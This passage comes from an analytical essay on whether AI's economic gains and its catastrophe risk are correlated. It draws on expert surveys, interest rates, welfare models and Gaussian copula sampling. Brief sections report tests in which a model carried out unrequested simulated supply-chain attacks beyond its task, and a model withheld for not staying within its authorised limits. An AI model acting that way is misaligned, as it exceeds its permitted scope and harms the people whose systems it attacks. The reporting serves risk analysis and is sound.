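| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Every figure in the table is higher in the rapid scenario, so the forecasts support positive dependence. The strength of that dependence is harder to judge. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the two catastrophe forecasts imply a yearly probability of about 0.04% in the slow scenario and 0.21% in the rapid one. That is a fivefold rise, while total growth rises by a factor of only 1.75. If all growth is attributed to AI, as in Jones's simple model, the benefit-cost ratio g/δ is about two-thirds lower in the rapid scenario.

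But some of that growth would happen without AI. Karger and colleagues put the typical long-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters at 1.7% a year. Against that baseline, AI adds 0.3 points of growth in the slow world and 1.8 in the rapid one, a sixfold increase that is slightly larger than the increase in risk. Against their medium-run figure of 2.0%, AI adds nothing in the slow world. The same forecasts can therefore make fast progress look like a much worse trade-off than slow progress or a slightly better one, depending on a difference of a few tenths of a point in the baseline.

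Forecasters on the panel also seem to expect the yearly risk of catastrophe to peak and then fall in both worlds, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, although the medians for different dates may come from different people. In the rapid world, the implied yearly probability is about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% for the rest of the century. In the slow world, it is about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% from then to 2050 and 0.02% afterwards. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it gives policy and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that any catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

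A third difficulty is that the scenario explains only part of the uncertainty about growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how fast AI will improve. Economists' forecasts were fairly close together overall but spread out under the rapid scenario.

This limits the correlation that AI progress can create between growth and danger. In a simple linear model where progress is the only factor they share, their correlation is √(ab), where a is the share of the variation in growth that progress explains and b is the share of the variation in danger that it explains. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the correlation is 0.32. Even if progress explained all the variation in danger, the correlation would stay below about 0.7 as long as a is under one half. The remaining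 variation in growth and danger may also be correlated. For example, rapid adoption could raise growth and put AI in charge of more dangerous equipment.

These forecasts also provide little evidence about the high-growth worlds that dominate the theoretical papers. Growiec and Prettner consider growth of 20% to 30% a year, and Jones uses 10%. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 3.5% growth by 2050, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay about the same survey, reports that economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. A respondent who expected explosive growth would be far in the tail of this survey, and a median doesn't show whether such people also expect more danger.

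Matching each person's growth forecast to the same person's catastrophe forecast would help measure the link. This may soon be possible, because the Institute's panel answered questions about AI's economic effects in an earlier wave and its next wave is about AI's benefits.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The best-known numbers on AI and extinction come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version, which also covers the 2022 round. A fourth round, run in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them.

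One question in these surveys seems to cover both gains and catastrophe. Respondents are told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome.

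Many researchers therefore think the stakes are high in both directions, but the question can't measure the dependence between g and δ. Each respondent splits 100% among mutually exclusive outcomes, so giving more to one leaves less for the rest. If respondents split it among five outcomes with no tendency to favour or pair any of them, the correlation between any two would be −0.25 simply because the total is fixed. The question is also about how the future turns out, whereas a simulation requires the growth rate while AI is in use and the danger in the same world.

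Other questions come closer to measuring the link. Some respondents estimated the chance of explosive technological progress after machines reach that level. The median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,637 answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The main text presents the two sets of answers separately. About 300 people answered each question on explosive progress, and if AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, about 280 of them also answered an extinction question. That is enough to estimate a correlation to within about 0.12 either way, though it would be a correlation with technological progress, not consumption growth.

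The successive rounds also allow a rough comparison over time. The date below is the year by which respondents in aggregate gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The risk is their answer to the general question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment.

| Survey round | Date with a 50% chance | Mean risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
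| 2022 | 2060 | 15.7% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 16.2% | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18.3% | 10% |

The researchers' expected date has moved earlier and their estimate of the risk has risen, as positive dependence would predict. But when the date moved most, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, mean risk rose by only half a percentage point. Over the same year, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome in the five-way question fell from 14% to 9%. Three survey rounds with changing samples are too few to fit a trend.

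Researchers also disagree about whether faster AI progress would be good for humanity. AI Impacts asked them what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Their choices would tend to reflect whether they think speed brings mainly danger or mainly benefits. But the answers don't identify a correlation between the two, because someone may expect speed to bring more of both and still welcome it.

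The surveys have attracted strong criticism, including a Scientific American article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Lashkari quotes the author Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the work part of a "well-funded panic campaign", and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objects that many questions start from the existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

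The AI Impacts surveys have some undisputed weaknesses. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 when asked about tasks, but by 2116 when asked about occupations. Grace and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw examples of low-probability events. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts used to build its list.

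These weaknesses affect the correlation differently from the average. Some people give high numbers to any question about an unlikely event, so they would report high odds of both explosive progress and extinction. This creates a positive correlation even if their views of the two are unrelated. Non-response can have the opposite effect. If researchers are more likely to answer when they think AI will be either wonderful or terrible, the data will be missing those who expect little of either. Losing these cases, where both numbers are low, pushes the correlation down. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

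### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

A Monte Carlo run needs a joint distribution of growth and danger, which describes the combinations that a single person or analyst considers possible. Even a perfect survey would not directly give this distribution, because a correlation across respondents shows whether people who expect more growth also expect more danger.

Suppose one expert thinks AI is an ordinary technology and gives equal odds to growth of 1% with a hazard rate of 0.3% and to growth of 3% with a hazard rate of 0.1%. A second expert expects a transformation and gives equal odds to growth of 9% with a hazard rate of 1.3% and to growth of 11% with a hazard rate of 1.1%. Both believe that better-aligned AI is safer and more useful, so the correlation between growth and danger is −1 for each expert. If a survey asks for one best estimate of each number,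 the first expert answers 2% and 0.2% and the second answers 10% and 1.2%, so the correlation across respondents is +1.

An analyst who finds both experts equally credible should allow for all four combinations. These combinations have a correlation of +0.90, because the experts' estimates differ by much more than either expert's own uncertainty. An analyst persuaded by only one expert should use −1. In general, the total covariance between g and δ equals the average covariance within each person's beliefs plus the covariance between people's average answers. A survey that collects one number per person for each question measures only the second term.

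The missing within-person part is probably large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel behind the catastrophe forecasts, which began with 339 experts. It reports that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made up about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions. If the same even split held for both g and δ, the overall correlation would be the average of the within-person and between-person correlations. A correlation of 0.6 across respondents would then be compatible with any overall correlation from −0.2 to 0.8.

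Asking the same person about slow and rapid progress avoids much of this problem, because the difference between the two answers reflects that person's own beliefs. The scenario forecasts are therefore better evidence than the AI Impacts surveys. The fivefold rise in catastrophe risk still compares two medians, which may come from different respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute did calculate a related figure for each respondent, AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress.

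### Dangerous abilities and general ability

Tests of existing systems provide evidence that doesn't rest on opinion. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into a Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and its GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, scores 167.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people then install. The rates combine a model's ability to carry out the attack with its tendency to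 go beyond its instructions, and by this combined measure the newer model was more dangerous.

Two models from one company can't establish a correlation. A longer series wouldn't be enough either, because any two quantities that rise year after year are correlated over time. Cyber skill and general ability could both be rising because developers train on more computer code. For a simulation, the relevant question is whether, at a given date, a world where AI turned out more capable than expected would also be more dangerous than expected.

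The sign of the correlation depends on how safety is measured. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with general capability. Those benchmarks would suggest that more capable systems are safer, a negative dependence between capability and risk. But those models are now several generations old, and a high score may reflect better understanding of the question more than better conduct. A system can improve at recognising harmful requests and still become more dangerous when it pursues a goal on its own.

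### Systems that developers and governments held back

There is some evidence that developers withhold systems they think are unsafe. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Customers lost whatever benefits the model would have brought, at least for a time, because of how it behaved.

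On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Shortly before, the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June directive didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public. Forecasters who expected early restrictions pointed to Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model, while those who expected later ones argued that voluntary restraint by companies substitutes for government action.

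These cases support the withholding channel, but they don't show how dangerous AI would be at a given growth rate. Withholding a model from the public may cut the benefits by more than the danger, because the developer still has the model and accidents can happen in training and internal testing.

Withholding dangerous systems also distorts the data on released ones. Suppose capability and danger both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 across all the systems developers build, but developers never release a system with above-average danger. The correlation among released systems is then only about 0.33. Comparing public models can therefore understate the link between capability and danger, and the bias grows as developers become more cautious.

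### What interest rates can show

Financial markets offer another possible source of evidence. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that an expectation of either fast growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers must then offer more to attract savings. In the standard model without uncertainty about the parameters, the real interest rate is

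r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future for other reasons. Growth and extinction risk both push the rate up, so a high rate doesn't distinguish them. With γ = 1, a rise of 3 percentage points could mean 3 points of extra growth, 3 points of extra hazard, or some of each. A low rate is more informative, because it is evidence against investors expecting much of either. Even so, it reveals the level of the two together and not whether they are linked.

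In principle, long-term rates depend on the correlation. If g and δ are uncertain, the yearly return on a bond that matures in T years is approximately ρ plus the expected value of γg + δ, minus T/2 times the variance of γg + δ. That variance includes the term 2γ·Cov(g, δ), so a higher covariance lowers long-term rates.

The effect of the dependence on interest rates is too small to observe. Suppose again that g is 5% or 15% and δ is 0.5% or 1.5%, each with equal odds, and set γ to 1 and ρ to zero. The ten-year interest rate is 9.8% if the two are independent, 9.6% if their correlation is 0.8, and 10.0% if it is −0.8. A change of 0.2 points in investors' expected growth would move the rate as much as either correlation does. Economists don't know investors' expectations that precisely, and rates also respond to government borrowing, central banks and the demand for safe assets. Economists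 therefore can't infer the sign of the dependence from an observed interest rate.

### The distance from tests to growth and extinction

The measurements above don't capture g or δ directly. Benchmark scores describe what a system can do in a test. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to treat the scenarios as descriptions of capability, not adoption, since regulation, social norms and integration difficulties could delay adoption. Their literature review cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that realistic near-term adoption adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It also cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries. The two estimates measure different kinds of productivity, but they still differ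 far too much for a benchmark score to stand in for g.

Many forecasts of AI danger also don't isolate δ, the yearly risk of extinction. The median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing at least $100 billion by 2050. The forecasts for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by then were 1% to 5%, but even that could leave most people alive. The AI Impacts questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that asked about extinction alone, in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause it by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%. Spread evenly over the period, those answers imply hazard rates of about 0.005% and 0.04% a year.

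A cyber test measures an early step on one possible path to extinction. To get a hazard rate from it, an analyst would also need to know how often real attackers or uncontrolled systems would succeed against working defences, how often their success would cause mass deaths, and how often those deaths would end in extinction. Nobody has measured the last of these probabilities, and there is no past frequency to estimate it from.

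## How dependence changes expected welfare

Surveys and tests leave the correlation between the AI growth rate and the hazard rate uncertain, so an analyst needs to know how much a wrong guess would change the answer. If society fixes the number of years of AI use in advance, dependence affects expected welfare through a single term.

### Expected welfare as a product plus a covariance

In Jones's simple model, welfare in one draw is S·u, up to a constant factor that is the same for every option. S is the probability of surviving T years of AI use, and u is the survivors' yearly utility from consuming exp(gT) times as much as people do today. Expected welfare, E[S·u], is the average of S·u over all draws.

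The covariance of two uncertain numbers measures whether they tend to be above their averages in the same draws. It is positive if they do, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. As the textbook chapter *Covariance and correlation* shows, it equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging this for S and u gives

E[S·u] = E[S]·E[u] + Cov(S, u).

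Average survival, E[S], depends only on the marginal distribution of δ, and average utility, E[u], only on the marginal distribution of g. Pairing the same growth rates and hazard rates differently therefore leaves the product E[S]·E[u] unchanged and affects expected welfare only through the covariance between S and u. That covariance is zero when g and δ are drawn independently.

Positive dependence between g and δ makes the covariance between u and S negative, because draws with fast growth have high u and also tend to have a high hazard rate, which lowers S. A percentage point of survival is worth more when the survivors are rich, and positive dependence puts the lowest chances of survival in the richest futures. This lowers the value of going ahead with AI, even though the analyst's separate views on growth and danger haven't changed. Negative dependence raises that value by putting the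 highest chances of survival in the richest futures.

The formula requires T to be the same in every draw. It would not apply if the planner learned g and δ before choosing T, because T would then vary with both.

### Ten years of AI use

Suppose that society must choose between using AI for ten years and not using it. The AI growth rate is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, and the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.53%. With Jones's value of life, the utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c when γ = 2 and u(c) = 6 + ln c under log utility. Without AI, consumption stays at 1, so utility is 6 with certainty in both cases. These illustrative numbers put the choice close to break-even when γ = 2.

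| Draw | Chance of survival S | Consumption of survivors | Welfare S·u, γ = 2 | Welfare S·u, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2%, δ = 0.1% | 99.0% | 1.22 | 6.120 | 6.138 |
| g = 2%, δ = 1.53% | 85.8% | 1.22 | 5.304 | 5.320 |
| g = 18%, δ = 0.1% | 99.0% | 6.05 | 6.767 | 7.722 |
| g = 18%, δ = 1.53% | 85.8% | 6.05 | 5.865 | 6.693 |

If growth and the hazard rate are drawn independently, each row has a 25% chance. If high growth always comes with the high hazard rate, only the first and last rows can occur, with a 50% chance each. If it always comes with the low hazard rate, only the middle two rows can occur, also with a 50% chance each. Expected welfare in each case is the average welfare of the rows that can occur.

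| How the draws pair g and δ | Expected welfare, γ = 2 | Expected welfare, log utility |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.014 | 6.469 |
| High growth with high hazard | 5.992 | 6.416 |
| High growth with low hazard | 6.036 | 6.521 |
| No AI use | 6 | 6 |

The formula gives the same results. With γ = 2, average survival is 0.924 and average utility is 6.508, and their product is 6.014. The covariance between survival and utility is −0.022 when high growth comes with high hazard and +0.022 when high growth comes with low hazard.

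With γ = 2, the recommendation depends on how the draws pair growth and danger. An analyst who draws the two rates independently would recommend ten years of AI use, while one who believes fast growth and high danger always go together would recommend none. Under log utility the covariance is more than twice as large, at 0.053, but AI use is ahead by 0.469 with independent draws, so no pairing reverses the recommendation.

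In this example, the effect on expected welfare is proportional to the correlation between g and δ. With γ = 2, the recommendation changes only if the correlation exceeds about 0.65, which means that growth and hazard are both high or both low in more than 82% of draws. At a correlation of 0.32, a value from the earlier calculations of how strong the link might be, expected welfare is 6.007 and using AI is still slightly better.

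A utility of 0.022 a year is worth about 2% of today's consumption, or roughly $860 a year for an average American. That is a large sum over a whole population and an indefinite future, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about the hazard rate. With independent draws, raising the higher hazard rate from 1.53% to 1.6% lowers expected welfare to 5.994, which also reverses the recommendation.

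The share of draws in which AI beats stopping can move in the opposite direction from expected welfare. Under log utility, the share rises from 75% with independent draws to 100% when high growth comes with high hazard, while expected welfare falls. With γ = 2, the share is exactly 50% under all three pairings.

### When a positive correlation is enough

*Increasing Generalized Correlation* (Epstein and Tanny, 1980) defines a basic step that makes two uncertain numbers more correlated. The step moves a little probability from combinations where one number is high and the other low to combinations where both are high or both are low, without changing either number's marginal distribution. This raises expected utility if an increase in one number is worth more when the other is high, and lowers it if the increase is worth less.

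When AI is used, extra growth is worth less at a high hazard rate because people are less likely to survive to enjoy it. Shifting probability from mixed combinations of growth and hazard (one high, one low) to matched ones (both high or both low) therefore lowers expected welfare. In the example with γ = 2, taking one percentage point from each mixed combination and adding one to each matched combination lowers it by 0.00086. Going from independence to complete positive dependence moves 25 points, which lowers it by 0.022. Positive dependence lowers expected welfare for any utility function that rises with consumption, so it also hurts a planner with no risk aversion.

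A positive correlation between the growth rate g and the hazard rate δ doesn't always lower expected welfare, because the coefficient summarises the whole joint distribution in one number. Suppose g and δ take one of three equally likely pairs of values: 2% and 1.53%, 18% and 0.1%, or 34% and 2%. Their rank correlation is +0.5. But with γ = 2 and ten years of use, Cov(S, u) is +0.004, so this positive correlation slightly raises expected welfare.

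This happens because utility is nearly flat at high consumption. Raising growth from 2% to 18% adds 0.65 to utility, while raising it further to 34% adds only 0.13. The comparison between slow and moderate growth therefore matters most, and the slower world is the more dangerous of the two.

A stronger condition, positive quadrant dependence, rules this out. Two variables meet it if, for any pair of thresholds, both are below their thresholds at least as often as they would be under independence. Egozcue, Fuentes García and colleagues (2010), in *Revisiting Grüss’s inequality*, use a formula of Hoeffding and Cuadras that computes a covariance from the differences between these joint probabilities and their values under independence. If growth and the hazard rate meet the condition, none of these differences is negative, so Cov(S, u) can't be above zero for any T or any increasing utility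 function. The three-value example fails the condition because growth of 2% never occurs with a hazard rate of 0.1%, whereas under independence it would in one draw out of nine.

The condition holds in the simplest version of Jones's argument that growth and danger are correlated. If g and δ both rise with AI capability and depend on nothing else, S falls with capability while u rises with it. A falling function and a rising function of the same uncertain number have a covariance of zero or less, by an inequality of Chebyshev's that Egozcue sets out in *Covariance Inequalities*. If alignment also varies, and makes AI both safer and more useful, the inequality no longer applies and the covariance can have either sign.

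### Why risk aversion limits the effect

Risk aversion changes the size of the covariance. The table repeats the ten-year example with four values of γ, holding the utility of today's consumption at 6.

| Risk aversion γ | Highest possible utility | Independent draws | High growth with high hazard | High growth with low hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit | 6.991 | 6.901 | 7.080 |
| 1 | no limit | 6.469 | 6.416 | 6.521 |
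| 2 | 7 | 6.014 | 5.992 | 6.036 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.845 | 5.835 | 5.856 |

The covariance shrinks from 0.089 at γ = 0.5 to 0.011 at γ = 3, because a more risk-averse planner sees less difference between a sixfold rise in consumption and a 22% rise. The recommendation depends on how growth gains are paired with catastrophe risk only at γ = 2. At lower values of γ, the gains from growth are large enough to justify AI use in every case, and at γ = 3 they are too small in every case.

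When γ is above 1, the upper limit on utility also limits the covariance. Under Grüss's inequality, the starting point for Egozcue and colleagues, the size of a covariance can't exceed a quarter of the product of the two variables' ranges. Survival probability lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 2, utility lies between 6 and 7 as long as AI doesn't make people poorer than they are today, so the covariance can't exceed 0.25 in size.

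The limit of 0.25 is far higher than is plausible, because reaching it would require half of all futures to have limitless consumption and certain extinction, and the other half to have no growth and certain survival. If the chance of extinction over the period never exceeds 20%, the limit falls to 0.05. Dependence can then change the recommendation only if expected welfare with independent draws is within 0.05 of the value of stopping.

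In the ten-year example, dependence can change whether AI use beats stopping only when the higher hazard rate falls in a narrow range. With γ = 2 and the other numbers held fixed, that range is 1.50% to 1.66%. AI use beats stopping under every pairing below it and loses under every pairing above it. Under log utility the range is 2.86% to 3.71%, about five times as wide.

Using AI for longer widens the gap in survival between safe and dangerous futures, but with γ = 2 it also brings utility close to its limit in both slow and fast futures, so the covariance eventually falls. In the example, the covariance under complete dependence peaks at about 0.047, after 37 years of use. By then expected welfare is only about 5.2, so stopping is better however growth and risk are paired. Under log utility, the covariance at 37 years is 0.59.

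The effect also depends on the value assigned to life. Adding a constant to the utility of every living person raises the value of survival but leaves the covariance unchanged, because covariance depends only on differences in u. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption, the covariance in the ten-year example would still be 0.022, but expected welfare with independent draws would be 11.56, well below the 12 from stopping.

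Growiec and Prettner's planner values life far more highly than Jones's. At γ = 1.5, the largest possible covariance is about 0.12% of today's utility, compared with 8.3% using Jones's value of life. Dependence could hardly matter in their calculation because faster growth adds so little to welfare. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction at γ = 1.5, compared with 45% under log utility.

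The choice of γ therefore matters more than the choice of correlation. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, which they say matches most estimates from individual behaviour. They think a value of 1 or less could better describe a decision made by the few risk-tolerant leaders they expect to be in charge. But in these models γ determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Economists can study only the first, and Growiec and Prettner warn that the same value may not suit both.

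### Longer lives raise the limit

The limit on utility applies to consumption. In a second model in the same paper, Jones also lets AI lengthen lives, which changes the results dramatically. He adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive in each future year. People are born at a constant rate b and die from disease, ageing and accidents at a yearly rate m. The simple model's yearly hazard rate δ is replaced by a single extinction risk, written D here, that occurs when society adopts AI.

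For γ = 2, with today's population and consumption both set to 1, welfare if humanity survives is

U(g, m) = 7/(ρ − b + m) − 1/(ρ − b + m + g)

where ρ is the discount rate. The first fraction is what people would get if they always had the maximum utility of 7, and the second is what they lose because consumption is finite. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − D)·U with AI exceeds U without it. Jones sets ρ − b at 1%. Without AI, growth is 2% and mortality is 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He then calculates the highest one-time risk worth taking for several kinds of AI.

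| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth, same mortality | Infinite consumption at once, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption adds only about two percentage points to the acceptable risk. In a Stanford GSB Insights article (2024), Jones says 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", meaning a moment when growth becomes infinite. Halving mortality adds 24 points to the acceptable risk.

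Without AI, U is 325. Infinite consumption would only remove the formula's second fraction, raising U to 350. Halving mortality raises the first fraction from 350 to 467, because people live longer and more of them are alive at once. With growth still at 2%, this brings U to 438, which is enough on its own to justify a one-time risk of about 26%.

Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. Both change the number of people alive, whereas extra consumption has diminishing marginal utility. An extension of Jones's simple model for effective altruists illustrates this by letting the population grow at rate n while AI is in use. This rate is subtracted from the hazard rate δ, so if δ is 1.53% and n is 0.5%, the planner acts as if δ were 1.03%.

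Mortality gains therefore also enlarge the covariance. Suppose AI is equally likely to be modest, leaving growth at 2% and mortality at 1%, or powerful, raising growth to 10%. The one-time risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The table gives expected welfare as a percentage of welfare without AI, with γ = 2.

| What powerful AI does | Independent draws | Powerful AI is the riskier | Powerful AI is the safer |
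|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth only | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| 10% growth and mortality halved | 101.8% | 98.8% | 104.8% |

When powerful AI also halves mortality, the covariance is eight times as large as when AI brings only growth, and it determines whether adopting AI is worthwhile. Dependence also affects the recommendation over a wider range of values for the higher one-time risk, from 28% to 40% instead of 3.9% to 4.1%.

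An analyst who expects AI to lengthen lives therefore has much more reason to worry about dependence. For that analyst, the correlation between medical progress and extinction risk matters more than the correlation between consumption growth and extinction risk. The two could differ, because a system that can design new medicines may also be able to design pathogens, while rapid growth could come from automating office work, which has no such connection to pathogen design.

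These results rest on assumptions that many people would reject. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would make them more cautious. The model also counts the extra people alive because of lower mortality. With a constant birth rate, lower mortality raises population growth permanently, but Jones shows that permanent growth isn't essential to the results. If the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

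Discounting limits the value of longer lives, just as the cap on utility limits the value of consumption. With ρ − b at 1%, an AI that abolished ordinary death and delivered infinite consumption would raise U to 700, slightly more than twice its value without AI. When Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for an AI that brings infinite consumption and halves mortality rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. For an AI that brings infinite consumption but leaves mortality unchanged, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a patient planner has more future to lose and gains little from extra consumption.

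In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold is 33%.

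This calculation counts years of life and leaves out consumption, so no cap on consumption limits the effect of dependence, which can be very large. Suppose that success would bring a life expectancy of 60 or 1,400 years with even odds, and that the chance of extinction is 10% or 90% with even odds. The average number of years left is 365 with independent draws, 97 if the longer lives come with the higher risk, and 633 if they come with the lower risk. All three exceed the 40 years expected without launching, so launching is better in every case. With a 3% discount rate and constant death rates, the 40 years are worth 18.2 years today and the three cases are worth 13.5, 11.3 and 15.7, so launching is worse in all of them. Dependence changes the expected number of years more than sixfold, but in this example only the change in discount rate reverses the result.

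## Drawing linked values with a copula

The covariance between survival and utility depends on which growth rates and hazard rates occur together. To make the two rates dependent, a simulation has to draw them jointly without changing the distribution of either. The usual tool is a copula, a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution.

### Sklar's theorem

A copula works with percentiles instead of values. If the AI growth rate g is uniform between 0 and 20%, growth of 15% is at the 75th percentile, because three-quarters of draws fall below it. Converting both the growth rate and the catastrophe risk to percentiles removes everything specific to their marginal distributions and leaves only how their percentiles are paired.

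Let G(x) be the probability that the growth rate is at most x, and D(y) the probability that the hazard rate is at most y. Let H(x, y) be the probability that both are true. By Sklar's theorem, published in 1959, there is a copula C for which

H(x, y) = C(G(x), D(y)).

*The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) presents Sklar's theorem in two parts. First, any copula combined with any marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals, so an analyst can choose distributions for growth and danger before choosing how to link them. Second, every joint distribution has a copula, so the method doesn't rule out any pattern of dependence in advance.

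The simplest copula is C(u, v) = u·v, which makes the two numbers independent. In the earlier example, where g was 5% or 15% and δ was 0.5% or 1.5%, the share of draws with both numbers low is C(0.5, 0.5), which was 25% under independence, 45% under positive dependence and 5% under negative dependence. Many copulas produce the same table when the marginals take only a few values, as here, but only one copula fits a given joint distribution when both marginals are continuous.

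Analysts usually set the strength of the link with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the two sets of values and ignores their size. Ordinary correlation also depends on the marginal distributions. Suppose that g is uniform and that the analyst is unsure of δ by a factor of about 4.5 either way (a standard deviation of 1.5 in the logarithm). Even if ranking the simulated worlds by growth and by danger gives exactly the same order, the ordinary correlation is only 0.42, while the rank correlation is 1. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, trace common mistakes about correlation to the assumption that rules for the normal distribution and its relatives hold for all distributions.

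### The Gaussian copula, step by step

The most widely used copula pairs values the way correlated normal (bell-curve) variables are paired. Its one parameter, ρ, runs from −1 to 1. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend it to decision analysts because it works with any marginals and requires only a correlation for each pair of inputs. The computer makes each draw in four steps.

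1. Draw two independent numbers, z1 and z2, from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Keep x1 = z1, and calculate x2 = ρ·z1 + √(1−ρ²)·z2.
3. Convert x1 and x2 to percentiles, u1 = Φ(x1) and u2 = Φ(x2), where Φ(x) is the probability that such a normal number falls below x.
4. Use the growth rate at percentile u1 of its own distribution and the hazard rate at percentile u2 of its own.

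The second step links the two numbers because z1 now affects both. The squares of the weights ρ and √(1−ρ²) add up to 1, so x2 has the same normal distribution as z2. Its percentile is therefore still uniform between 0 and 1, and the marginal distribution of the hazard rate doesn't change.

Clemen and Reilly also give the formula ρ = 2·sin(πr/6) for converting a target rank correlation r into ρ. A target of 0.5 needs ρ = 0.518.

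Suppose g is uniform on 0–20%, δ is uniform on 0–2%, and the two normal draws are 1.0 and −0.5. Then x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.518 × 1.0 + 0.856 × (−0.5) = 0.09. These fall at the 84th and 54th percentiles, so the draw has 16.8% growth and a 1.07% hazard rate.

With independent draws, the same −0.5 would have put the hazard rate at the 31st percentile, or 0.62%. The fast growth in this draw pulled the hazard rate up. After ten years of AI use with γ = 2, welfare in this draw is 6.12 with the link and 6.41 without it. In draws with slow growth, the link pulls the hazard rate down.

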